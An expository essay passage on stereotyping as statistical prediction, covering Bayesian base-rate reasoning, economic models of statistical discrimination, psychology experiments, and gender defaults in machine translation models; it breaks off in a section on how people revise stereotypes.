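# Stereotyping as learned statistical inference in people and machines

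## What it means to call stereotyping a kind of prediction

A stereotype is a belief that links membership of a social group to a trait or behaviour, such as the belief that nurses are women or that the Dutch are tall. Social scientists have argued for about a century over where such beliefs come from and how true they are. Machine learning researchers came to the subject much later, when they noticed that systems trained on human records and writing reproduced many of the same associations. The two fields share the idea that stereotyping is a form of prediction. When people must guess something about a stranger and know only what group the stranger seems to belong to, they rely on what they have learned or heard about that group.

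In *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, Cao and Banaji (2016) told 574 people that Jonathan and Elizabeth were a doctor and a nurse, and asked which was the doctor. The names indicated only sex. When asked directly, most participants favoured neither. The same participants also took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair one thing with another, and most paired Jonathan with "doctor" more readily. Cao and Banaji call this result a belief, which is a stretch because the test measures speed. It does show that the association was in place before participants had learned anything about either individual.

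Machine translation can require a similar guess. Turkish has a single pronoun, *o*, for "he" and "she". *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* (Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji, 2018) opens with two Turkish sentences about a doctor and a nurse, neither of which indicates sex. Google's translator turned them into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

That example is old, but defaults of this kind have outlived it. In the tests of *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), Llama 2, a large language model (a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word), chose masculine forms about 85% of the time when the source sentence held no clue to gender. For TowerInstruct, a translation model with further training in following instructions, the figure was about 75%. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translations, reports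 a masculine default in both of the models it covers. Llama 2 and TowerInstruct are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so the percentages may not carry over. Nor are they error rates, since such sentences have no correct answer. They measure what comes out when the input leaves the matter open. (A model that wrote "he" for everybody would have a default without having an occupational stereotype. It is the nurse in Google's translation who gives the stereotype away.)

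Experience seems to give a person a default expectation, much as training data give a model a default output. The similarity could be shallow, depending on how each default forms and what it takes to change it.

### Belief, feeling and act

In *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping*, Fiske distinguishes three kinds of bias that people run together in everyday speech. A stereotype is a cognitive bias, a belief about a group; prejudice is an emotional bias, a feeling towards the group; and discrimination is a behavioural bias, unequal treatment of its members.

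Stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination can each occur without the others. A landlord may like students but refuse to let a flat to one, believing that students are noisy. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means treating people differently because of beliefs about their group's average or variability rather than out of dislike. The landlord discriminates on the basis of a stereotype, without prejudice. Another landlord may dislike students without being able to name anything they do wrong. The distinction also matters for machines, because a translation model can contain associations and produce unequal results, but prejudice is a feeling and has no obvious counterpart in the model.

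Scholars disagree over whether a stereotype must be false by definition. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, use the word for inaccurate generalisations. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, also include accurate ones. The stereotype that the Dutch are tall is accurate, for example, while the stereotype that the Irish have red hair is true of only about 10% of them. They quote the psychologist David Schneider's summary of the research on accuracy, that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate". The wider usage suits the study of prediction better, because somebody has to check a prediction before calling it wrong. It also allows that acting on an accurate stereotype may be unfair.

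### Base rates, priors and posteriors

The terms used in prediction are easiest to learn from a table of counts. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the number of people in each occupation and the percentage who are women. Its 2025 averages give the following figures for two restaurant jobs, in thousands.

| | Chefs and head cooks | Waiters and waitresses | Both jobs | Share who are chefs |
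|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 380 | 530 | 910 | 42% |
| Women | 136 | 1,224 | 1,360 | 10% |
| Everyone | 516 | 1,754 | 2,270 | 23% |

Suppose a stranger holds one of these two jobs. A base rate is the share of a group that has a given trait. Here, the base rate of being a chef is 42% among the men and 10% among the women. Each figure is also a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given another. In this case, it is the probability that the stranger is a chef, given the stranger's sex.

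About 74% of the chefs are men, but only 42% of the men are chefs. Someone who reasons from "most chefs are men" to "this man is probably a chef" has confused these two conditional probabilities and will be wrong more often than right. Knowing the stranger's sex changes the probability of each job a great deal, but the best guess is "waiter" for both men and women, and that guess would be right 77% of the time overall.

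The default expectation, or prior, is what an observer expects of a person before learning anything beyond the group label, which is the category the observer has put that person in. An observer who knew the table would have a prior of 42% for a man. Real observers do not know the employment statistics, so their priors may come from a handful of acquaintances or from television, and may be badly wrong.

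Now suppose the stranger is carrying a roll of kitchen knives, and that 90% of chefs and 5% of waiters carry one, regardless of sex (these percentages are invented). Among men, 342,000 chefs and about 26,500 waiters would carry knives, so a man with knives has a 93% probability of being a chef. Among women, about 122,000 chefs and 61,000 waiters would carry them, so the probability is 67%. These probabilities are posteriors, which are expectations that combine the prior with evidence about the individual. Bayes's theorem is the general rule for calculating them. The knives multiply the odds of being a chef by eighteen for both the man and the woman, but their posteriors differ because their priors differ. The stranger's sex would stop affecting the probability only if the evidence settled the matter, as it would if no waiter ever carried knives.

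People's own estimates can come close to this arithmetic. Cao and colleagues asked participants to imagine a man and a woman at the same hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and to estimate the probability that each was the doctor. The average prior was 68.7% for the man and 29.6% for the woman. Participants then learned that one of the two had performed surgery, which is strong but not conclusive evidence because nurses perform some minor operations, such as removing skin cancers. The average posterior rose to 86.4% among the 152 people who heard this about the man and to 78.0% among the 142 who heard it about the woman. The researchers also calculated what the posteriors should have been from each participant's own estimates of how often doctors and nurses perform surgery. These averaged 87.7% for the man and 72.2% for the woman, so participants were almost exactly consistent about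 the man but gave the woman a somewhat higher probability than their own estimates implied.

People can be consistent in this way and still be wrong, because the calculation takes their prior as given. A false prior, updated correctly, still gives a false posterior, at least until the evidence becomes overwhelming. People also do not necessarily approve of the reasoning. In a separate study by the same researchers, 93% of participants said that a man and a woman who had both performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors.

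Defaults can also persist after evidence that should have overridden them. When Cao and Banaji told participants that Elizabeth was the doctor, the participants said that she was, but on the sorting task they still paired Jonathan with "doctor" on average, though less strongly than before. Translation models show a similar pattern. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* found that when sentences indicated a person's gender, Llama 2 got the gender right in 81% of the masculine cases and 23% of the feminine ones. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025), which tested translation involving German, also found gender bias in most systems despite clear grammatical markers in the text, although the one large language model it tested did better than the traditional translators.

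### How a supervised learning system works

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from examples that come with the right answer attached. To build one that guesses restaurant jobs, an engineer would collect records of many workers. Each record is an example. The facts in it that the system may use, such as age, sex, working hours and whether the person carries knives, are its features, and the known answer, "chef" or "waiter", is its label. (The word is an unlucky one. A *group* label such as "woman" would normally enter the system as a feature.)

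The model is a formula with adjustable numbers that set how much each feature counts. Fitting, or training, changes those numbers step by step to bring the formula's outputs closer to the known answers. Nobody has to write a rule connecting knives with chefs. If the connection exists in the examples, fitting will tend to raise the number attached to knives, and it will do the same for any other feature that helps, including sex.

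With sex as the only feature, a well-fitted model that outputs probabilities would reproduce the last column of the table, giving 42% for every man and 10% for every woman. This is the simplest way a trained model can hold a base rate. A large language model learns by a similar procedure, but no one needs to supply the answers by hand because the text already contains the next word.

A model that does well on its training examples may still do badly on new ones. Suppose the training records include only four left-handed workers, all of them chefs. A flexible enough model can fit that coincidence as closely as it fits the real link between carrying knives and being a chef, and it will then misjudge left-handed waiters. This is called overfitting, and it happens when a model learns accidents of the sample along with patterns that hold more widely. Engineers guard against it by setting some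 examples aside before training and testing the finished model on them. The usual warning sign is a much lower score on those examples than on the training examples.

The cases set aside for the test normally come from the same records as the training cases, so they have the same faults. This limits the test whenever the examples concern people. If managers had habitually recorded women who cooked as "kitchen assistants", the model would learn to do the same, and its predictions would match the mislabeled records in the test.

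### Where stereotypes come from

Social scientists had developed three broad explanations of stereotypes well before anyone compared stereotypes with trained models. These explanations differ in how far they treat a stereotype as an inference from evidence.

Economists take the idea of stereotyping as prediction furthest. In the models of Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973), an employer who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be rationally relies on facts about the applicant's group. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2014) explain in *Stereotypes*, an early version of their later article, that stereotypes in these models stand in for missing information and are accurate on average. Arrow showed that employers' expectations can help to create the group differences they accurately predict, because people who expect to be passed over have less reason to train. The obvious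 problem with the economic account is that widespread and lasting mistakes, such as the belief that the Irish are typically red-haired when most are not, are hard to explain if stereotypes are rational beliefs.

Cognitive psychologists also treat stereotyping as inference, but they don't assume that people do it well. They argue that because attention and memory are limited, people rely on mental summaries of groups and on rules of thumb, which save effort but introduce errors. For example, sorting people into categories makes members of other groups seem more alike than they are. Another error is illusory correlation. Members of a minority and bad behaviour are both rare, and an observer who notices rare things will tend to link the two even where no link exists. Bordalo and colleagues work in this tradition and hold that many stereotypes exaggerate real differences.

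Motivational explanations attribute stereotypes to what they do for the people who hold them. One version appeals to group loyalty. In experiments by Henri Tajfel and colleagues (1971), dividing people into arbitrary groups was enough to make them favour their own, and later theorists added that people want their group to compare well with others. Theories of social dominance and system justification offer another version, in which stereotypes make an existing hierarchy look deserved. Bai and colleagues write that in such explanations motivation "triumphs over accuracy".

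On a motive-based account, a stereotype is not fundamentally an inference. Tajfel's result challenges the view that stereotypes are always inferences, because arbitrary groups give people no evidence to infer from. But Bordalo and colleagues point to facts that motive alone does not easily explain. Many stereotypes are favorable to the group they describe, and some change as the group's circumstances change. For example, Americans stereotyped Jews as uneducated at the start of the twentieth century and as high achievers by the end of it.

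The three accounts differ mainly on how stereotypes arise, and less on what happens afterwards. Someone who adopted a belief out of loyalty, or to excuse a privilege, can still use it as a prior when guessing about a stranger.

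## From a group average to an expectation about one person

A stranger in a restaurant is either a chef or not, but much of what people want to know about one another is a matter of degree, such as how good an applicant would be at a job. The prior is then an average, such as the mean skill of the applicant's group, and the evidence about the individual is often a number too, such as a test score. Edmund Phelps gave economists a rule for combining the two in his 1972 article "The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism". Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated the rule in the form that many later economists use. They also argued that the rule probably does not explain most of the discrimination in labour markets.

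### Deriving the rule

Suppose an employer gives every applicant a test. Write *q* for an applicant's true skill, which the employer cannot see, and *y* for the score, which the employer can. The model starts from the assumption that

*y* = *q* + *u*

where *u* is error, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. Errors average zero and have nothing to do with skill. Within the applicant's group, skill varies around a mean of α. Because the errors cancel out over many people, α is also the group's mean score.

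Scores within a group differ partly because skill differs and partly because of error. The reliability of the test, γ, is the share of the variation that comes from skill:

γ = Var(*q*) / [Var(*q*) + Var(*u*)]

Var is the variance, the usual measure of spread. If skill has a variance of 60 and error a variance of 40, the reliability is 0.6.

Now take an applicant who scores 20 points above the group's mean. Some of those points reflect skill and some reflect luck, and the employer cannot tell how they divide in this case. Across the whole group, though, each extra point of score goes with γ extra points of skill on average. (The best straight line for predicting skill from scores has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the scores. Since error is unrelated to skill, that covariance is simply Var(*q*), and the slope is γ.) With a reliability of 0.6, the employer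 should put 12 of the 20 points down to skill. In general,

estimate = α + γ(*y* − α) = (1 − γ) × group mean + γ × individual score

Bayes's theorem gives exactly this result if skill and error are both normally distributed, as Aigner and Cain assume. If they aren't, the rule is still the best linear prediction. The group's mean is the best estimate for every applicant if the test is worthless, and it gets no weight if the test is perfectly reliable.

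Two applicants both score 70, but one comes from a group that averages 50 and the other from a group that averages 60. With a reliability of 0.6, the estimates are 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 70 = 62 and 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 66, so the employer expects four points more from the second applicant. A test with a reliability of 0.9 would give estimates of 68 and 69. The gap is always the difference between the group means multiplied by 1 − γ.

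Both estimates are below 70, even the one for the person from the higher-averaging group, because high scores tend to include some good luck. If everyone in the lower-averaging group who scored 70 took a second test of the same quality, their new scores would average about 62. This effect is called regression to the mean, and the rule accounts for it.

Statisticians use the same rule for other purposes. They call it shrinkage because it pulls a raw figure towards an average. They also call it partial pooling because it lies between ignoring the group and treating all its members as identical. If two of a new hospital's first four surgical patients die, its true death rate is probably not 50%. A statistician would pull that figure strongly towards the rate for similar hospitals, but would pull it less once the hospital had treated four thousand patients.

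An employer can follow the rule without knowing the algebra. Aigner and Cain point out that an employer could measure workers' actual skill after hiring them and fit the line to the records. This is supervised learning, with the score and the group label as features. Given enough records from the two groups in the example, even a very simple model would learn to add 0.6 points to its prediction for each point of score, and four more points for anyone in the higher-averaging group.

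### What the rule leaves open

The rule's distinction between group and individual information is less sharp than it looks. The economist Lester Thurow had defined statistical discrimination as judging people on the average characteristics of their groups rather than on their own. Aigner and Cain ask whether a test score is really a person's "own" characteristic, or whether it just places the person in the group of people with that score. A score of 70 predicts skill only because of how skilled other people who scored 70 turned out to be. Anyone who objects to judging people by sex but accepts judging them by test scores therefore needs a reason beyond the fact that sex is a group label.

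Equally skilled people also get different estimates depending on their group. Applicants whose true skill is 65 will score 65 on average. With a reliability of 0.6, their estimates will average 59 if they come from the group with a mean of 50, and 63 if they come from the group with a mean of 60. Yet among applicants with the same score and label, the estimates match true skill on average. Aigner and Cain call this an "apparent paradox". It arises because the employer predicts skill from a score, while an able applicant predicts the estimate from their skill.

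Aigner and Cain do not count this as economic discrimination, because each group's average pay would match its average productivity. If one group has lower skills because of worse schooling, they would place the discrimination in the schooling. They add that the law may define discrimination differently and that pay in line with expected productivity is not necessarily good policy. (Whether it can be wrong to act on an accurate average is a question for later.)

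All this assumes that the employer has the averages right. An employer who mistakenly believed in a ten-point difference would produce the same four-point gap even if the groups' averages were equal. Aigner and Cain expected competition to drive such employers out of business, whereas *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) treats mistaken beliefs as a source of discrimination in their own right.

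### When a test measures one group better than another

A group label can matter even when the group averages are equal. Suppose two groups both average 50 on a test, but the test has a reliability of 0.8 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. A score of 70 then leads to an estimate of 66 for someone in the first group and 60 for someone in the second. A score of 30 leads to estimates of 34 and 40. An employer has less reason to trust the second group's scores and so pulls them further towards 50, which hurts strong candidates from that group and helps weak ones.

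Aigner and Cain cite a 1973 review by Robert Linn as evidence of unequal reliability. It found that the SAT, the American college admissions test, predicted college grades less well for black students than for white students. Phelps had assumed the opposite pattern, and evidence that old may not describe today's tests. But Aigner and Cain argue that unequal reliability does not by itself lower a group's average pay, because the losses at the top and the gains at the bottom cancel out. The average falls only if something else makes the losses count for more than the gains.

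A cutoff has this effect. Suppose skill in both groups has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the employer hires only applicants whose estimated skill is at least 60. About 16% of each group are that skilled. An applicant from the well-measured group needs a score of 62.5, which about 13% of the group will reach. An applicant from the badly measured group needs a score of 70, which only about 8% will reach. The rule estimates low scorers' skill as higher than their scores, but they gain nothing because they still fall below the cutoff. The employer has no false beliefs and no dislike of either group. Aigner and Cain, who credit the idea to the psychologist Robert Thorndike, thought it fitted college admissions better than the labour market.

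Employers' caution about risk could have a similar effect. An employer who hires from the badly measured group is less sure of what each worker will be like, and might offer lower pay to compensate. Aigner and Cain worked out this explanation in detail but were not convinced by it. Large firms can absorb a few bad hires, and employers who mind risk less would bid for the underpaid workers. A large pay penalty would also give people a reason to design a better test. Aigner and Cain put the pay gap between black and white workers with the same schooling at perhaps 10 to 30%, which seemed to them too large to be explained by caution.

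*A Characterization of "Phelpsian" Statistical Discrimination* (Chambers and Echenique, 2018) gives a more recent version, which concerns matching workers to jobs. In one example, there are three types of worker, A, B and C, who are equally common in two groups. The first job earns the firm 1 unit from an A and nothing from anyone else. The second earns half a unit from a B, 3 units from a C and nothing from an A. In one group, the firm can identify the A workers but cannot tell a B from a C. This does no harm, because B and C workers belong in the same job, and the firm earns 1.5 units per worker. In the other group, the firm can identify the C workers but cannot tell an A from a B. It earns the most by putting all the A and B workers in the first job, which wastes the B workers, and it makes only 1.33 units per worker. If competition makes firms pay workers what they bring in, the second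 group will earn about 11% less despite having the same skills.

The example also shows that a group can suffer even when employers don't know less about it than about other groups, contrary to a natural reading of Phelps. In both groups, the firm can identify one type with certainty but confuses the other two. Chambers and Echenique write that the firm has "different" information about the groups, and not necessarily "better" information about either. Which group loses depends on the jobs available.

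### What repeated observation does to the label

A single test is unusual outside an admissions office. Employers see their workers every day, and each new observation reduces the weight of the label. If the errors in several tests are independent, averaging *n* of them divides the variance of the error by *n*. The weight on the group mean then falls from 1 − γ to

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ + *n*γ)

The table continues the earlier example, with a reliability of 0.6 for each test and two people who both average 70.

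| Tests taken | Weight on the group mean | Estimate if the group averages 50 | Estimate if the group averages 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 67.6 | 68.8 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 68.8 | 69.4 |

After ten tests, the label makes a difference of little more than half a point to the employer's expectation. The generalisation about the groups is as accurate as before, because the group averages have not changed, but the employer has less use for it.

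Independence is hard to achieve. If one supervisor makes all ten assessments and underrates the worker every time, the average will also be too low, and an employer unaware of the error will grow more confident in the wrong figure with each assessment. An employer who knew the size of the error could add it back, as Aigner and Cain note for tests that underrate a whole group by a constant amount.

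In *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, Altonji and Pierret (2001) devised a way to look for this process in wages. Their method uses one fact that employers can see at once, such as years of schooling, and one that researchers can see but employers cannot, such as a score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which participants in a large American survey had taken. A new employer has to pay people roughly what workers with the same amount of schooling are worth on average. As employers see the work itself, pay should follow actual skill more closely. Over a career, the test score should therefore become a better predictor of pay, and schooling should become a worse one among people with the same score.

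The wages of 2,976 men, followed up to 1992, fitted this pattern. At the start of their careers, men whose AFQT scores were one standard deviation higher earned no more than other men with the same schooling. Ten years later they earned about 7% more. Over the same decade, the premium for an extra year of schooling fell from about 8% to about 6%. The pay of a worker's sibling, which employers also rarely know, did not predict his wages at first but became a strong predictor later.

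When Altonji and Pierret did not allow the effect of the test score to grow, the schooling premium barely changed over the ten years. The theory also implies this. If employers were right on average about what schooling is worth, then as workers gain experience, employers learn who is above or below that average but have no reason to revise it.

Another possible explanation for the evidence is that abler workers receive more training and so pull ahead for reasons unrelated to what employers learn. Training would not obviously explain why schooling comes to count for less, which favours the learning account. But Altonji and Pierret concede that they cannot fully separate the two explanations, because employers may train the workers who have impressed them.

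Altonji and Pierret write that firms "form stereotypes that are rational given their information", though most people don't have schooling in mind when they talk about stereotypes. They found a different pattern for race. If employers had used race as they used schooling, black workers would have started on lower pay than white workers with the same schooling and test scores, and the gap would have shrunk as employers got to know them. But the estimated gap was about zero at the start and widened by roughly 12% over ten years. Altonji and Pierret conclude that statistical discrimination by race played a relatively minor role in wages.

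Altonji and Pierret's finding counts against only one mechanism, and only in wages. Their estimate of the starting gap is imprecise, with a standard error of about six percentage points. The study leaves out hiring, where employers know least about people and a label should matter most. Altonji and Pierret also acknowledge that a gap that widens over a career could also come from unequal access to mentors, training and promotion.

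### Whether people's beliefs fit together

Wages are indirect evidence of how anyone reasons, because they reflect what many employers do over years. Psychologists have asked people for percentages and checked whether the answers are consistent.

In 1978 Clark McCauley and Christopher Stitt asked people what percentage of Germans are industrious. They also asked what percentage of the world's people are industrious, what percentage of industrious people are German, and what percentage of the world's people are German. By Bayes's theorem, the answers to the last three questions determine the answer to the first. If a participant says that 45% of people are industrious, that 60% of industrious people are German and that 30% of the world's people are German, those answers imply that 45 × 60 / 30 = 90% of Germans are industrious. McCauley and Stitt found a correlation of 0.91 between the percentages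 people gave for Germans and the percentages implied by their other three answers.

In a 2024 replication, 2,652 people answered such questions across three experiments. The questions covered eight groups, including women, gay men and lawyers. The correlations were 0.80, 0.78 and 0.79. Participants also thought that traits stereotypical of a group were on average 13 to 20% more common in that group than in the world at large, and that other traits were less common in the group. This supports treating a stereotype as a belief about a conditional probability, and in particular about how a group differs from people in general.

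A high correlation means that the stated and calculated percentages rise and fall together, but they can do that while being far apart, so it does not show that people have coherent probabilities in their heads. A further analysis restricted the calculated percentages to values between 0 and 200, even though no consistent set of answers could produce a value above 100. Many participants guessed that lawyers make up between 1 and 20% of the world's people, when the true share even in the United States is about 0.4%. The correlations also compare averages for each group and trait, so individual inconsistencies could largely cancel out.

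Some participants may also have been reluctant to say what they thought. In the first two experiments, participants rated flattering traits as more typical of Black people than of people in general, and traits from familiar negative stereotypes as less typical. The researchers suspected that participants were avoiding prejudiced answers, but a questionnaire designed to measure that motive did not predict who answered this way.

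### Weighing evidence about one person

The surgery study by Cao and colleagues is nearer to the situation in the rule because participants received evidence about an individual, and their posteriors came close to the ones their own estimates implied. In a later study, 348 people judged how likely it was that someone who had communicated with air traffic control during a flight was the pilot. They gave a probability of 89.7% for a man and 67.8% for a woman, while their own estimates implied 94.0% and 63.1%. In both studies, the gap between the probabilities for the man and the woman was smaller than participants' other answers implied, so the label had, if anything, slightly too little influence.

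The researchers compared this account with a simpler one, in which people only judge how much someone resembles a typical doctor. Resemblance would explain why participants thought the man was more likely to be a doctor, but it would not predict specific probabilities, and participants' estimates were close to those the first account predicted. The procedure may have helped them, though, because they had to state their prior as a percentage immediately before they heard the evidence and gave a posterior. People forming an impression of a new colleague don't get that help.

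This design also cannot detect when participants misjudge the strength of the evidence, because it takes their estimates of it as given, along with their priors. The median participant thought doctors were only about two or three times as likely as nurses to perform surgery, which looks much too low. Someone who underrates the evidence this way gives the label too much influence but still passes the consistency test.

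Economists have found this kind of error in artificial hiring tasks. Models of statistical discrimination usually assume that employers update correctly, but some reviewed in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) let employers learn from mistaken models or rules of thumb. In *Non-Bayesian Statistical Discrimination*, Campos-Mercade and Mengel (2022) combined a model of this kind with two experiments. They found that employers who gave too little weight to individual signals discriminated more against disadvantaged groups than employers who updated correctly would have. In their data, correct updating accounted for about 40% of the hiring gap and faulty updating for another 40%. The remaining 20% was unexplained or possibly due to dislike.

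Such an error can be large. Under the rule, an employer who treats a test's reliability as 0.6 when it is really 0.9 will put the two applicants who scored 70 four points apart instead of one. Three of those four points come from the employer's distrust of a good test. Campos-Mercade and Mengel likewise found that the excess discrimination mattered most when the signals were very informative. They also found that it discouraged able workers from disadvantaged groups from getting an education, as one would expect if employers gave too little weight to the result.

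### When the label should no longer count

Sometimes the evidence about a person fully answers the question, and the group label should then get zero weight. Cao and colleagues note that statistical accuracy and equal treatment no longer conflict in such cases. The same three researchers had tested cases like this in 2017, in experiments with 5,138 participants in total. In one scenario, a charity invites people to an event solely on the basis of whether they are doctors or nurses, and it favours doctors. A person's sex helps in guessing whether they were invited only because it is a clue to their occupation, so once the occupation is known, a male nurse and a female nurse have the same chance of an invitation.

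Participants, however, rated a female nurse's chance of an invitation at 5.58 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a male nurse's at 3.70. For doctors the order was reversed, with men at 6.18 and women at 4.36. In both jobs, participants gave higher ratings to people whose sex matched the stereotype. The researchers found similar results for race, nationality and age, and called this error base rate intrusion.

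Participants made mistakes about objects as well. In a parallel scenario, a factory keeps intact spoons and throws away broken ones. Metal spoons break less often than plastic ones. Participants thought the factory less likely to keep a plastic spoon even when they knew whether it was broken. So people generally have some difficulty ignoring a clue that no longer adds information. The pattern for spoons was different, however, because plastic counted against a spoon in every case.

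The nurses' ratings are odd because the scenario made nurses unlikely to be invited, yet female nurses scored well above the middle of the scale. Some participants may have answered a different question, such as how likely an invited person was to be a female nurse. The researchers added a comprehension check and got the same result, but they were still concerned enough to redesign the task. They removed the statements about how many men and women the charity would invite and about which jobs men and women usually do, and they described the people as specific individuals. The ratings then came out almost equal, at 4.61 for the female nurse and 4.46 for the male nurse. Making only one or two of these changes was not enough. People seem able to ignore an irrelevant label, but they do so much less readily when the description keeps drawing attention to group differences.

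The results of Cao and Banaji's sorting task were less encouraging. A score of zero indicates no preference, and a negative score means that a participant pairs Jonathan with "doctor" more readily. The average score was −0.43 at the start. It was −0.20 among participants who then learned that Elizabeth was the doctor, and −0.43 among those who learned that Jonathan was. Among those who learned something irrelevant, it was −0.30, because practice alone brings scores closer to zero. The experiment gave similar results with a scientist and an artist, and with invented names, Lapper for a man and Affina for a woman.

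Cao and Banaji's conclusion that implicit beliefs are "relatively impervious to counterstereotypic facts" seems too strong given their own control experiment. It used two men, Matthew and Benjamin, so that sex gave no clue to which was the scientist. Average scores began near zero and ended on the correct side of it, at −0.06 or 0.10 depending on which man participants had learned was the scientist, a difference of 0.16. In the experiment with Jonathan and Elizabeth, the averages for people who had learned opposite facts differed by 0.23, so the facts moved people at least as much when there was a stereotype. But the scores had a different starting point, and the facts did not move them far enough to overcome it.

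Cao and Banaji singled out 81 people whose first scores were close to zero, and found that even they did not pair Elizabeth with "doctor" after learning that she was one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the whole sample averaged −0.43 and the test is far from perfectly reliable. Some of the 81 will have scored near zero by luck. Under the shrinkage rule, their second scores would tend to fall back towards the average whatever they had learned in between.

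These results do not test Bayesian reasoning, as Cao and Banaji acknowledge, because a score based on speed is not a probability. They also do not show that anyone would treat Elizabeth as a nurse, since participants gave her the right job when asked directly.

### Making the judgment and condemning it

In the surgery study, the 93% of participants who called the man and the woman equally likely to be doctors also had a low opinion of anybody who disagreed, which complicates the interpretation of their direct answers. Cao and colleagues told them about a person who thought the man more likely to be a doctor. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated that person's statement an average of 2.1 for fairness, 2.3 for accuracy and 2.4 for intelligence. In another study, participants who could share 30 cents gave an average of 4 cents to such a person and 10 cents to someone who had called the man and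 the woman equally likely.

These participants and the ones whose own estimates followed Bayes's theorem were different people, so the contrast between them does not prove that anyone was inconsistent. The study of pilots avoided this problem by having the same 348 people give their own probabilities for the pilot and then answer the question about surgery. 79% said that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors, and on average they rated the person who disagreed as unfair and inaccurate. Even those who rated that person most harshly had given the male pilot a higher probability than the female one, about 92% versus 81%.

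People do not object to every judgment of this kind. When asked whether a man or a woman who had carved up a pig was more likely to be a butcher, at least a third of participants chose the man, and they rated a person who said so only slightly below the middle of the scale. The results were similar for firefighters and construction workers. Statistics cannot fully explain the difference, since the share of men is similar among butchers and doctors. Cao and colleagues suggest that the status of the job may matter, or the strength of the norm that women should have equal access to it.

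They also offer an explanation that would clear the critics of hypocrisy. Someone who says the man is more likely to be the doctor could be a careful statistician or a sexist, and participants may believe that most people who say such things are sexists. If so, participants who condemned the speaker would also be using a base rate, in their case to judge the kind of person who makes such remarks. The researchers did not test this explanation.

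## How people learn which groups matter and revise what they expect of them

The rule for combining a group average with a test score takes the group as given. It does not explain why an employer would sort applicants by schooling rather than handedness, or what the employer should conclude from an applicant who is far from the average. People have to work out both from experience, often without being told which people belong to the same group.

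### Finding groups without labels

Someone who starts work in a large office soon notices that certain colleagues tend to side with one another. Psychologists call this way of discovering groups social structure learning. Gershman and Cikara (2023), in *Structure learning principles of stereotype change*, treat it as a problem for Bayes's theorem. The observer compares the possible ways of dividing people into groups:

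probability of a grouping, given what people did ∝ probability of what they did, given the grouping × prior probability of the grouping

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the likelihood, which is high when the members of each group act alike. The second is the prior, which favours a small number of groups. Without the prior, an observer could explain everyone's actions by putting each person in a group of one, but those groups would not help predict how a new person will act.

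Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl vote on which films to watch. Ana and Ben always agree, and Carl always votes the other way. There are five ways to divide three people into groups. The table shows how probable each becomes, assuming that every group prefers one side in each vote and its members take that side 90% of the time.

| Grouping | Before any votes | After 1 vote | After 3 votes | After 5 votes |
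|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 33% | 18% | 2% | under 1% |
| Ana and Ben together, Carl apart | 17% | 40% | 79% | 92% |
| Ana and Carl together, Ben apart | 17% | 9% | 1% | under 1% |
| Ben and Carl together, Ana apart | 17% | 9% | 1% | under 1% |
| All three apart | 17% | 25% | 18% | 8% |

The priors in the first column come from the Chinese restaurant process, a formula named after an imaginary restaurant where new customers tend to join the fuller tables. Once *n* people are in groups, the next person joins a group of *g* people with probability *g*/(*n* + *c*) and starts a new group with probability *c*/(*n* + *c*). The observer creates new groups more readily when *c* is larger, and *c* is 1 here. Ben therefore joins Ana with probability 1/2, and Carl then joins them both with probability 2/3, so the prior probability that all three are in one group is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

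Under this formula, larger groups are more likely to gain new members. In *Social Group Discovery, Structure, and Stereotype Updating*, Martinez, Krasner and colleagues (2025) suggest that this may be why people fall back on familiar categories such as race, age and gender even when the evidence supports finer ones.

In machine learning, finding groups in unlabelled examples is called clustering. It is a form of unsupervised learning because the examples come without right answers. In the best-known method, k-means, an engineer chooses the number of clusters. The program then alternates between assigning each example to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its examples. The Chinese restaurant process is a standard tool when the number of clusters is unknown, so the psychological theory and the engineering method use the same mathematics.

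They also share the practical problem that adding people soon produces too many possible groupings for any computer to check. Ten people can already be grouped in 115,975 ways. Gershman and Cikara picked a short list of plausible groupings by hand and had their program score those. People must also narrow the list, and they may not rely on statistics alone. *Motivated Categories* argues that social hierarchies and people's own motives influence which categories they try first, and that people may stop looking once a convenient category seems to work.

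There is some evidence that people learn in roughly this way. *Social-Structure Learning*, a review, reports that experiments with adults and children support the Bayesian account over simpler ones in which people only compare individuals two at a time. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reports a similar pattern with objects. After seeing that objects fell into two groups with different effects, people tended to assign a new object to one of the groups, and how they interpreted an observation depended on which group seemed more likely.

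Once people have sorted others into groups, they can form impressions of a group faster than of its individual members. *Stereotypes as Bayesian Inferences* found this when people saw only a little of each person. Every observation of a member is also evidence about the group, so people have more evidence about the group than about any one individual.

### Why one exception seldom changes a stereotype

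Gordon Allport noticed in 1954 that people protect a belief about a group by "admitting exceptions". They put members who don't fit the belief into a separate category and keep believing the same thing about everyone else, which later psychologists named subtyping. The simplest theory of stereotype change, which the psychologist Myron Rothbart called bookkeeping in 1981, leaves this out. It assumes that people add every member they meet to a running average, so someone who met enough exceptions would gradually change their mind.

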